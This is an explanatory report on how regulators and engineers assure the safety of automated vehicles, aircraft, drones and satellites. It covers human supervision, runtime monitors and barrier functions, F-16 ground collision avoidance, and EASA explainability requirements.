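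The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) describes 18 months of testing and 1.6 million kilometres of European driving data. RDW said that strict monitoring of the driver makes the system safer than other driver assistance systems, in a statement quoted in *Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) officially approved in Netherlands* (Juurikas, 2026).

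RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the authority used recent Tesla models without the system for comparison. RDW also collected its own data and is still monitoring the system on the road. *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026) says that RDW's data experts repeated Tesla's statistical analysis and that RDW reported 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents.

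If incidents happen at a constant rate, driving 24 million kilometres without one shows with 95% confidence that they occur less than once every 8 million kilometres. This rate is for the car and driver together. The system might have made no dangerous errors, or it might have made one every 100,000 kilometres and drivers caught all 240. An authority can therefore use this rate to judge whether the combination is safe enough, but not to work out how much of the safety comes from the driver.

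Results from one version of FSD Supervised may not apply to another. RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. In June 2026, Finland's transport agency was still assessing the Dutch approval, with particular attention to Finnish conditions (Traficom, 2026).

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the international rules for these driver assistance systems. UNECE hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules that many countries apply. The regulation acknowledges that drivers supervise less as systems improve, and requires manufacturers to counteract this.

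The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. In the original version, a driver whose hands leave the wheel must get a warning within five seconds, or within ten if the car can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. For a driver who looks away, the latest permitted responses are:

| Time since the driver looked away | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to look at the road |
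| 8 seconds | A stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | The car starts bringing itself to a safe stop |

If the car has to begin this last response more than once, it must lock the driver out of the system until they next start the car.

Uber's test vehicle was not subject to these rules, but its data show which lapses such warnings can catch. During an earlier lap of the same road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds, long enough to trigger all four responses. Her last glance before the crash lasted about five seconds, during which the car travelled about 100 metres at 44 mph. The first warning might have come only as she was already looking up. The regulation also requires a strategy for repeated short glances, which might have caught her sooner because she had already looked down many times.

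A driver can also look at the road without thinking about it. Current monitoring cannot directly detect this, according to the regulation, so a car may classify a daydreaming driver as attentive.

UNECE requires the car's actions to remain "controllable", given the driver's reaction time. It defines controllability as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided in a hazardous situation, which is similar to the catch rate c. The regulation does not set a minimum value.

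The approval authority carries out or witnesses track tests of the system, such as one in which a dummy pedestrian crosses in front of the car at 5 km/h. Each basic test needs two successful runs, and the test driver may not correct the steering, so these tests measure what the car can do by itself. The authority also checks the driver warnings in practical scenarios and audits the manufacturer's evidence that its monitoring works. A car could pass a warning test by sounding an alarm at the right time, even if many ordinary drivers would respond too late.

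One requirement is that the car must have automatic emergency braking, which the assistance system may not switch off or suppress. This addresses a weakness in Uber's design and protects people even when the driver has stopped paying attention.

The rules are also giving the system more freedom. Vezess reports that changes agreed in January 2026 allow some systems to start a lane change or overtake without the driver's approval, and to combine this with hands-free driving on motorways. The original text already specifies at least three seconds' notice of such manoeuvres where possible. An April 2026 proposal, listed by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let cars omit hands-on warnings on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, a speed at which a car travels 108 metres in three seconds.

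### The rescues that nobody counts

Supporters of human supervision can reply that crash reports show only its failures. People also rescue systems from situations the designers did not foresee, and a successful rescue usually leaves nothing to investigate.

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, consider human drivers still better than AI at combining contextual clues, although they expect AI to improve. For example, a car's sensors may find the same amount of free space on a motorway and on a street beside a school. A human driver who sees a waiting school bus and knows that lessons have just ended will slow down, because children may step out between the parked cars.

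UNECE also relies on this ability. In its regulation, it accepts that a system may not follow every traffic rule in every country, and expects the driver to make up for it. Manufacturers must report information each year, including serious crashes, distance driven and how often the car had to respond to an unavailable driver, but they do not have to report how often drivers corrected the system. An authority can agree with a manufacturer to collect more information.

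Uber's list of crashes includes one in which an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car instead. If the operator had missed the parked car, the list would not have included this rescue.

If rescues aren't recorded, the supervisor can seem less useful than they are, and the machine can seem safer than it is. Suppose a fleet has 10 accidents and its drivers prevent another 90. Someone who sees only the accidents may conclude that the machine makes 10 dangerous errors, when it makes 100. If the company then removed the drivers, accidents could rise tenfold.

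In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum recommends that authorities require reports of every system disengagement during automated vehicle testing, along with the distance driven and the type of environment. It adds that near-miss data may also be useful. Some takeovers prevent a crash, but drivers also take over because they are uncomfortable or want a different route. Uber's operators could mark a takeover as critical or routine. A developer could also simulate what the car would have done without the driver's intervention.

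### When can an authority count the supervisor?

An authority can reasonably count the supervisor as a safeguard if the supervisor has enough time to respond, can detect the error independently of the sensor or software that failed, and has shown in realistic trials that they catch such errors. A ship's officer with ten minutes and a clear view may qualify, but a drone pilot who has five seconds and sees only the drone's own detections would not.

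The trial should use ordinary users who have supervised the system long enough to get used to it. It should include long, uneventful periods and normal distractions, such as a phone within reach. At an unpredictable moment, the system makes a dangerous error in a simulator or on a closed track, and gives a warning only if it would in real use. The supervisor passes only if they prevent the accident.

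Each participant can be tested on only one unexpected error, because after the first they will be watching for another. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors catch at least 90% of errors, a trial needs 29 participants if all of them catch the error, or 46 in total if one misses it. The errors should include subtle ones in realistic proportions, since a trial with only obvious errors would overstate the catch rate.

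The trial also has to measure how often supervisors override the system's correct actions, including those that look alarming. To show that harmful overrides occur in fewer than 0.09% of correct actions, the developer would need about 3,300 independent encounters without a harmful override. Each participant can contribute many of these encounters before facing the system's error.

An authority can still give partial credit for a weaker result. If 45 of 60 participants prevent the accident, the observed catch rate is 75%, but the authority can be 95% confident only that the true rate is at least about 64%. It could then allow the machine at most 2.8 times the error rate it would allow without a supervisor, and less once it accounts for wrong overrides. If a software update makes errors rarer or harder to notice, the developer has to repeat the trial, because the old catch rate may no longer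 apply.

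## What must be shown when nobody can step in?

If a supervisor has too little time or information to catch an error, something else has to catch it. Aviation has little experience with this. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, explains that current safety arguments rely on an automated function handing control to a person when there is a problem. If no person is available, automation also has to handle the problem.

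Ullrich and colleagues see two ways to use AI safely in a driverless car. Either the AI never makes an error, or a separate component detects its errors and intervenes before they cause a catastrophe. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will never make an error, so most engineers work on detection and intervention.

### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks a system in operation and takes over or restricts it when a safety limit is near. Suppose a learned policy is flying a drone towards a mast, and the drone must stay at least 10 metres away from it. Several times a second, the software goes through these steps:

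1. **Propose.** The policy outputs a command, such as "continue at 15 metres per second".
2. **Predict.** The monitor uses a model of the drone's motion to calculate where that command would lead, and whether the drone could still stop or turn away afterwards.
3. **Pass or replace.** If the drone would stay within the limit, the command goes to the autopilot unchanged. If not, the monitor sends a safer command instead, such as a lower speed or a prepared escape manoeuvre.
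4. **Return control.** Once the policy's commands are safe again, the monitor lets them through.

The monitor does not depend on how the policy arrived at its command, so engineers can verify the monitor with ordinary methods and retrain the policy without repeating that work. They still have to test the policy, because a drone that constantly needs its monitor may be safe but is unlikely to complete its flight.

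### The control barrier condition

A control barrier function gives the monitor an exact rule for when to intervene. It measures the margin h between the current situation and the safety limit. The margin is positive on the safe side, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The monitor accepts a command u in situation x only if:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin would change under that command, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink, but no faster than α times its current value. At worst it follows h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it.

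For the drone, h is the distance to the mast minus 10 metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may approach the mast at no more than 0.5h metres per second. The table shows what happens if the policy's proposed speed stays at 15 metres per second.

| Distance to mast | Margin | Fastest approach allowed | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 40 m | 30 m | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
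| 30 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 14 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |

The table assumes that the drone can change speed immediately. Suppose it can brake at only 2 m/s². At 10 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop, but 30 metres from the mast it has only 20 metres of margin. The drone would later be unable to slow down in time to the speed the rule requires.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with this by building the escape manoeuvre into the margin. Their software simulates the manoeuvre from the current situation and finds the smallest margin along the way:

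h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min over θ from 0 to T of h(φ(θ, x)) }

Here φ(θ, x) is the predicted situation θ seconds into the manoeuvre, and T is the length of the prediction in seconds. The function h_b is zero or positive if the manoeuvre ends in a state the vehicle can safely maintain, such as hovering. For the drone 30 metres from the mast, full braking would end 5 metres beyond the limit, so h_I is −5 and the monitor should have acted earlier. At 40 metres and the same speed, the drone would stop 5 metres short of the limit.

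### What still has to be proved

The proof holds only if the monitor receives correct positions. If the monitor and the policy use the same camera and the camera misses the mast, the monitor approves the command that causes the collision. Suppose the policy makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million encounters, and the monitor misses one in 1,000. About one error per million encounters gets through. If 50 of the 1,000 errors come from objects that the shared camera missed, the total rises to about 51. Adding a second, different sensor for the monitor could then reduce the risk more than any improvement to its software.

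Switching also takes time. A fighter jet diving at 30° and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second, and it loses about another 210 metres while pulling up at 5 g. If the monitor acts 300 metres above the ground, the jet has 0.7 seconds to detect the danger, roll upright and build up to 5 g. A developer has to measure the longest delay on the real equipment, because the jet can crash in the worst dive even if the average delay is short enough.

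The fallback itself can be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a collision, but the taxi's software had failed to recognise that she was underneath. A developer therefore has to show that the fallback is safe in every situation that could trigger it, including those that the sensors have misread.

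Monitors can also intervene when nothing is wrong. A sudden unnecessary manoeuvre may injure passengers or send an aircraft towards other traffic, so the developer needs a limit on false interventions as well as on missed ones.

### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used an automatic fallback on fighter jets since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning, is designed to prevent crashes into the ground, a common cause of death among fighter pilots. Pilots can become disoriented, concentrate on a target until it is too late to pull up, or lose consciousness in a hard turn and be unable to respond to a warning.

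According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system combines GPS with a digital map of the terrain. It scans the ground around the aircraft's predicted path and starts a recovery at the last instant. The system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot can override the system.

The designers ranked their requirements, as Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports:

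1. **Do no harm.** The system must not put the pilot or aircraft in danger, for example by exceeding their limits.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and fly in close formation without being interrupted.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch off a system that interrupts ordinary low flying. Even if such a system prevented every collision when switched on, it might prevent fewer in practice. The designers accepted that some crashes would remain, and aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds that had occurred.

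The case for the system depended on good accident data. The Air Force had halted the programme in the 1990s. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the earlier analysis and found that it omitted the number of hours flown. After adding those figures, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

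Before the Air Force introduced the system, it flew 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries were representative of those in service, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 560 fail. But they were planned tests, with aircraft in known condition over mapped terrain.

### Counting the saves

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes a company executive who gives the same figures as minimums. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes another save, involving an F-22, in June 2020.

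Shapiro describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, after which his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor called "recover" over the radio with no effect. The jet then rolled upright and climbed. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the software had recovered it until the two watched the cockpit recording afterwards. Without that recording, nobody could have confidently counted this as a save by the software.

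Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. An Air Force forecast from around 2016 provides a rough check on the count. It used past accident rates to predict that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. The later count has already passed the forecast for lives and is close to the one for aircraft, so it is plausible. But the count comes from the manufacturer, leaves out any harm from false recoveries, and does not include flying hours, a gap Mapes also found in the earlier data.

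Military operators have found the record convincing enough to install the system on more aircraft. Popular Science reports that it is on all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s. The US Navy is about to begin installing it on two of its aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Systems that avoid other aircraft have proved harder to bring into service than those that avoid the ground. Unlike mapped terrain, another fighter can turn at any moment, so each aircraft needs the position, speed and altitude of the others. AFRL tested a combined system for avoiding ground and air collisions in 2017 and considered the software ready, but the fighters lacked a suitable encrypted data link to share this information. That was still the obstacle when AFRL described the project ahead of further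 tests planned for summer 2022.

### Why pilots leave it switched on

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 experimental test pilots. Avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust. To reduce false alarms, the engineers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. Those pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

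From these flights, the engineers worked out what they call a nuisance budget, which is the time between the point when a pilot would no longer find an automatic recovery annoying and the last moment when the aircraft can still clear the ground. If pilots normally pull up two seconds before that last moment, an earlier recovery would annoy them, so the budget is two seconds and all the delays in the system have to fit inside it. Earlier designs had used height above the ground, but the engineers found that a time limit worked for different aircraft.

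The pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work repeatedly and it flew the same recovery they had learned in training. Two arrows on the head-up display come together as a recovery approaches, so pilots know when to expect it. The arrows provide only limited transparency because they don't explain why the system will act, but a pilot flying near the ground has little use for an explanation.

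Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrows could also encourage pilots to take risks. A pilot who can see exactly how close the system is to acting might fly lower than before and rely on it as a safety net. The system's safety case assumes that pilots fly as they did without it. Interviews with 15 test pilots cannot show whether pilots in ordinary squadrons do so.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, a later survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, found that those who considered the system easy to use also tended to consider it useful, but the relationship was only of medium strength. Such a survey measures acceptance. To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers would have to compare how pilots fly with and without the system.

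### Barrier functions on a fighter jet

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a barrier-function monitor called Guardrails on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. They reported the results in 2026 and believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale aeroplane.

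Auto GCAS takes control completely. Guardrails instead blends the pilot's command with the escape manoeuvre, which was a level 180° turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−β max(0, h_I))

The engineer chooses β, which sets how early the monitor starts to intervene. Far from the limit, λ, the escape manoeuvre's share of the combined command, is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ is 1 and the pilot's input has no effect. With β = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the escape manoeuvre makes up 61% of the combined command and the pilot's input makes up 39%.

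In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 ft and then dive through a floor of 18,700 ft, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot flew straight at an invisible boundary. The aircraft turned until it was flying alongside the boundary, then stayed there for about 25 seconds while the pilot kept trying to roll towards it. As soon as the pilot steered away, the monitor gave back control.

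The monitor limited the commanded g-force to 4 g, but the measured force briefly exceeded this by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the floor, as control shifted back and forth. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less authority near the limit, but they chose not to.

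In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The monitor had no limit that would prevent this, and the model left out changes in airspeed. A proof covers only the dangers that engineers have written into it, so the aircraft can stay within every specified limit and still approach a danger they left out.

Even if the tests were a random sample of real situations, fourteen successes would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor works more than about 81% of the time. The tests do show that the method can run on a fast aircraft with a pilot working against it. A determined pilot is a reasonable substitute for a faulty network, though a network could produce errors that no pilot would, such as opposite commands several times a second.

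No learned system flew the aircraft in these tests, and no other aircraft was involved. Singletary and colleagues list traffic avoidance as future work. This would require an evasive manoeuvre as the fallback and a margin that includes the distance between the two aircraft. The monitor would also depend on predicting what the other pilot will do.

### Drones that lose their link

Many drones that lose radio contact climb to a preset height and fly home. This procedure handles the lost link but doesn't avoid a helicopter that crosses the route. Without an onboard avoidance system, the climb might take the drone into the helicopter's path.

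In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones avoid most of this problem by requiring the pilot to keep the drone in sight and give way to all other aircraft. Before the flight, the pilot must also make sure that the drone will not create an undue hazard if they lose control of it. The rules do not require the drone to detect traffic by itself. To fly beyond the pilot's sight, operators need a waiver and must persuade the FAA that they have another way to avoid aircraft.

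Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would replace case-by-case waivers for such flights with standard requirements. Drones would give way to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, but in much low-level airspace they would have priority over aircraft that do not. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards, and the operating company would take on much of the responsibility that now belongs to an individual pilot. The proposal does not authorize any flights, so operators have to work from the final text and its effective date.

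The proposed priority rule would make the technical task easier, because a drone can receive a broadcast more reliably than it can spot an aircraft with a camera. But pilots without a transmitter would have to see and avoid small drones themselves, and a collision avoidance system built only to this rule would not protect them.

In the European Union, drones in the lowest-risk category must also stay within sight. For riskier flights, the operator usually has to assess the risk and obtain an authorisation. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which EASA accepts for this purpose, sets targets for the risk ratio according to how likely the drone is to meet crewed aircraft. The ratio must be no higher than 0.66 where that likelihood is low, 0.33 where it is medium and 0.1 where it is high. EU product rules also require several classes of drone to have a predictable way to recover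 a lost link or end the flight with less danger to others.

Lost links can cause an operator to miss the target. Suppose a remote pilot's avoidance manoeuvres achieve a risk ratio of 0.25, and the link is down in 10% of encounters. With no onboard system, the overall ratio is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325, which just meets the medium target. If the link is down in 20% of encounters, the ratio rises to 0.4, which misses it. An onboard system with the same performance would keep the ratio at 0.25 in both cases.

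The developer therefore has to test avoidance with the radio switched off, including during the climb and on the way home. The tests should also cover what happens after the manoeuvre, because a drone that avoids an aircraft and then returns to its old route may meet the same aircraft again.

### Satellites: enough time, too many warnings

Satellite operators often have days to consider a possible collision, but they receive far more warnings than people can study closely. The US Space Surveillance Network tracks objects in orbit and sends operators a message when two are likely to pass close to each other. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026) reports that operators may receive hundreds of these messages a week for one satellite in low orbit. Software filters out most of them, leaving about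 two a week for an analyst to examine. The European Space Agency makes about one avoidance manoeuvre per satellite per year, so analysts examine roughly 100 warnings for every manoeuvre.

That is manageable for a few satellites, but a constellation of 5,000 would produce 10,000 such warnings a week, or about one a minute. Operators often postpone the decision because later measurements may show that no manoeuvre is necessary. This makes the problem worse, because it can leave only a few hours to finish the analysis, approve a manoeuvre and send the commands.

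Operators commonly move an uncrewed satellite if the probability of collision is above 1 in 10,000, and a crewed spacecraft if it is above 1 in 100,000. A large constellation needs a stricter limit because small risks add up. If its operator ignored 50,000 encounters, each with a probability just below 1 in 10,000, it could expect about five collisions. With a limit of 1 in a million, the expected number would be at most 0.05. The stricter limit means more manoeuvres, which use fuel and shorten a satellite's working life.

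SpaceX's Starlink satellites can plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres without a person approving each one. Luna and colleagues cite an older count of about 50,000 manoeuvres in six months, with a collision probability limit of 1 in a million. SpaceX reported about 144,000 manoeuvres to the US communications regulator for the six months to the end of May 2025, or nearly 800 a day. If an analyst spent half an hour on each, SpaceX would need about 50 analysts working full shifts every day.

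The manoeuvre counts alone do not show how safe the system is. They depend on the number of satellites, the amount of debris and the chosen limit. They also do not distinguish manoeuvres that proved unnecessary from those that prevented a collision. Outsiders would need to know how often the software failed to act and how close the satellites came to other objects.

### Knowing what the other satellite will do

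Automated manoeuvres by two satellites can cancel each other out. Suppose satellite A is due to pass 200 metres above satellite B. If both raise their orbits by one kilometre, they will still pass 200 metres apart. Satellites have no equivalent of TCAS, which coordinates avoidance manoeuvres between aircraft, and no formal rules about who should give way. Luna and colleagues warn that independent automated systems could respond to each other's manoeuvres with more manoeuvres.

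Operators often coordinate by email. In 2019 ESA had to move its Aeolus satellite away from a Starlink satellite after communication with SpaceX broke down. Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way and NASA's spacecraft generally stay on their planned paths, so that the two do not move towards each other. The arrangement works because NASA's spacecraft are predictable, but it does not settle what two automated constellations should do.

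To plan safely, an operator needs to know the other satellite's predicted path, how uncertain that path is, any manoeuvre already planned and who will move. It also helps to know the collision probability at which the other operator acts, because a satellite that moves at 1 in a million will often have moved before one that waits for 1 in 10,000. SpaceX has published predicted paths for its satellites since 2021, and China publishes daily bulletins for its space station. Many other operators treat manoeuvre data as confidential. According to Luna and colleagues, an avoidance manoeuvre can shift a satellite's position by up to 40 km, which can soon make an old prediction useless.

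When nobody can step in, an explanation is for other operators' software as much as for people. A precise, current statement of where the satellite will go is more useful than reasons, which the explanation does not have to give.

Luna and colleagues have also trained an experimental policy by reinforcement learning, separate from the automation that Starlink uses. In 1,000 simulated episodes in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, the policy avoided collisions in 97.5%, compared with 20.7% for a rule-based controller and 27.5% for a planner that used short engine burns. The low scores of the conventional methods suggest that the test was far more crowded than real geostationary orbit, where satellites rarely collide. With 25 failures, the policy would need a monitor or much more work before anyone could use it. A satellite operator would also have to compare it with the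 automation that already works, not only with simple baselines.

### Driverless cars: making the case for safety

Driverless cars have little time to plan and little empty space around them. Their developers write a safety case, a structured argument that breaks the claim "this car is safe enough" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the developer might have to show that the car detects her, predicts where she will walk, brakes in time and does no further harm if it hits her. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe would have failed on the claim about predicting where the pedestrian will walk.

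A safety case is useful because it makes gaps visible. A developer can still argue persuasively from weak evidence, so someone independent has to look for situations the safety case leaves out.

UNECE's Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision, turns part of the argument into an exact test. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than:

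v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed. The first term comes from the distance needed to remove that difference by braking at 6 m/s², which is v²/12. The second allows for a delay before braking takes effect. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The person in the driving seat gets at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, so the car has to handle such an emergency alone.

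An exact test works for one well-defined manoeuvre, but nobody can write a formula for everything that happens in a city. UNECE's newer regulation on automated driving systems, which negotiators prepared for adoption in June 2026, therefore relies on broader evidence:

- **Safety case:** the manufacturer argues that the system is free of unreasonable risk in its declared conditions.
- **Audit:** assessors examine how the company finds hazards, controls software changes and learns from incidents.
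- **Tests:** the authority checks the claims on a track and on real roads.
- **In-service reporting:** the manufacturer monitors its vehicles after approval, and reports serious incidents and regular data on performance.

The audit matters because an authority can test only a tiny share of possible situations and has to rely on the company to find the rest. Auditors look for problems like Uber's poor risk assessment before the Tempe crash.

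Test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release, just as test flights alone cannot for aircraft. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. To show this with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death. The developer has to combine less driving with simulation and track tests, then use reports from the road to check whether the combined evidence was right.

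Software updates complicate the case further. Ullrich and colleagues explain that engineers can currently approve each module separately and replace one without rechecking the whole car, as long as it meets its specification. This becomes harder when modules influence each other. Suppose the planner makes the car pull out because the prediction module predicts that another driver will brake, but that prediction is based on the plan to pull out. Each module may work as specified, but the car could still pull out in front of a driver who doesn't brake.

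### Comparing the four

| System | Evidence before release | Monitoring afterwards | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground avoidance | Flight tests with 1,670 automatic recoveries | Cockpit recordings and accident investigations | The air force that approves and flies it |
| Drones beyond sight | A waiver in the US; a risk assessment, usually with a target risk ratio, in the EU | Operator's records and accident reports | Mainly the operator |
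| Satellites | No common test for avoidance software | Tracking networks and operators' own reports | The operator under its licence, and the launching state if there is fault |
| Driverless cars | Safety case, audit and tests | Reports from the manufacturer | Increasingly the manufacturer, depending on national law |

The evidence is most direct for the F-16, because engineers could repeat the dangerous situation safely by treating a height well above the real ground as the ground. Car developers can safely repeat a few types of encounter on a track. Satellite operators can hardly do this at all, so they depend more on simulation and on sharing what happens in orbit.

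Cars have the most formal system for learning from incidents after release. Its value will depend on whether manufacturers report crashes that a fallback prevented as well as those that happened. The Air Force can replay a cockpit recording to see whether the pilot or the automatic system pulled the aircraft up. A driverless car could similarly record the learned system's command, the monitor's prediction and the command the car carried out. Investigators could then distinguish a bad decision by the learned system from a fallback that acted too late or caused harm.

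Responsibility is clearest where one organisation approves the system, operates it and keeps the records, as the Air Force does. For cars, countries are starting to name a responsible company in advance. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised entity to answer for how a self-driving vehicle behaves, and largely protects the person inside from prosecution for the way it drives. In orbit, the 1972 Liability Convention makes a state pay for damage to another state's satellite only if it, or people it is responsible for, were at fault. Without rules on who gives way, it may be hard to prove which of two automated satellites should have moved.

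## How much explanation do regulators and operators require?

A runtime monitor can replace a bad command even if nobody knows why the network produced it. The reasons still matter to operators deciding whether to let a manoeuvre continue, regulators approving the system and investigators examining its failures, but these groups need very different explanations. Most of what EASA has written on the subject is guidance, so developers have to work out how much of it applies to their system.

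### What each audience must be able to do

Vidot and colleagues name four groups that may need an explanation from a learned system on an aircraft: the system's designers, the authorities, the pilot and the accident investigator. EASA adds air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, and expects the organisation that operates the system to monitor it. Neither mentions the pilots of other aircraft, although an avoidance manoeuvre affects them directly.

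| Audience | What they must be able to do | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Person using the system | Judge whether a manoeuvre is appropriate, then follow, allow or override it | Seconds to minutes |
| Organisation operating it | Notice unexpected behaviour, and change the training or stop using the system | Days to months |
| Certifier | Judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and look for behaviour nobody intended | Months |
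| Accident investigator | Reconstruct what happened and find out why | Months |
| Other traffic | Predict where the aircraft will go | Seconds to minutes |

An engineer could use a heat map of a camera image to find a fault in a detector, but a pilot with 15 seconds to respond could not. The instruction "turn right" is enough for the pilot but of little help to an investigator.

### Explanations for the person using the system

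In Issue 2, EASA asks the developer to go through every output that matters to the user's task and decide what explanation it needs. Users should be able to judge from the explanation whether the system's decision is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content:

- the goal of the action
- the assumptions and context behind the training
- how the system normally gets from its inputs to a decision
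- which features of the current situation affected this decision
- any trade-off involved, such as between risk and cost
- where the data came from.

A pilot could not read all of this during an encounter, but can learn some of it beforehand. EASA counts what users learn in training as "latent explainability", because it helps them interpret the system's behaviour later. For example, pilots who know that ACAS X sometimes waits when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude are less likely to think it has failed.

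The amount of detail should depend on the user's expertise, the urgency of the situation and how much the user trusts the system. EASA reasons that a trusting user may accept a shorter explanation, but trust is a questionable guide because a user who trusts the system too much needs more chances to notice an error. EASA also has an objective that the system should not create over-reliance.

EASA's advice on when to give explanations is hard to apply to collision avoidance, because an avoidance turn is both tactical and time-critical. EASA says that the more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the more it should come before the action, but also that a real-time explanation does not help the user in a time-critical situation. A reasonable compromise is to show the intended action beforehand and give the reasons afterwards, or earlier if the user asks for them. The arrows that warn F-16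 pilots of an automatic recovery already work roughly like this.

In Issue 2, EASA has only one sentence on whether an explanation is correct, where it asks the developer to ensure the explanation's validity. EASA suggests ways to meet its objectives for content, detail and timing, but not its objective for validity.

Users also need to know when conditions have become unsafe for the system, early enough to act. Their training should include what to do when the system reports that it is outside its declared conditions or has low confidence.

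These explanations are needed starting at Level 1B, where the system recommends an action. At Level 1A, where the system only improves what the pilot can see, EASA considers the existing rules for cockpit design sufficient.

### Explanations and records for engineers and investigators

Development explainability applies at every level of authority. EASA expects the amount of explanation needed to depend mainly on the assurance level. The developer identifies who, apart from the users, needs an explanation, then chooses methods that help those people connect inputs to outputs, find remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour.

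Some methods describe the network as a whole, for example by finding the images that most strongly activate one part of it. Others explain a single output, for example by marking the pixels that influenced it. EASA refers to examples in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a joint project with the software company Daedalean. The report studies a neural network that detects other aircraft in camera images. EASA calls the methods illustrative because they apply mainly to image networks and research is still changing them.

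The system also has to report its confidence in each output, and check that its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within their limits. A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the outputs are correct. Of 1,000 detections reported with 90% confidence, about 900 should be real aircraft. If only 750 are, the system is overconfident.

EASA wants recorded data to serve three purposes:

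| Purpose | Who uses the data | What the data must show | Crash-protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | Operating organisation | Departures from expected behaviour, and trends over time | Not required |
| Continuous safety assessment | Developer | The same, including whether real inputs have drifted away from the declared conditions | Not required |
| Accident investigation | Official investigators | The sequence of inputs and outputs, interactions with the user, and unexpected behaviour | Yes, if the system is on an aircraft |

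Official investigators try to prevent future accidents, not to decide who was responsible. A court may therefore need further evidence.

The recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. If it started only after an alert, to save memory, it would not capture the most important failure, in which the detector misses an aircraft and so raises no alert.

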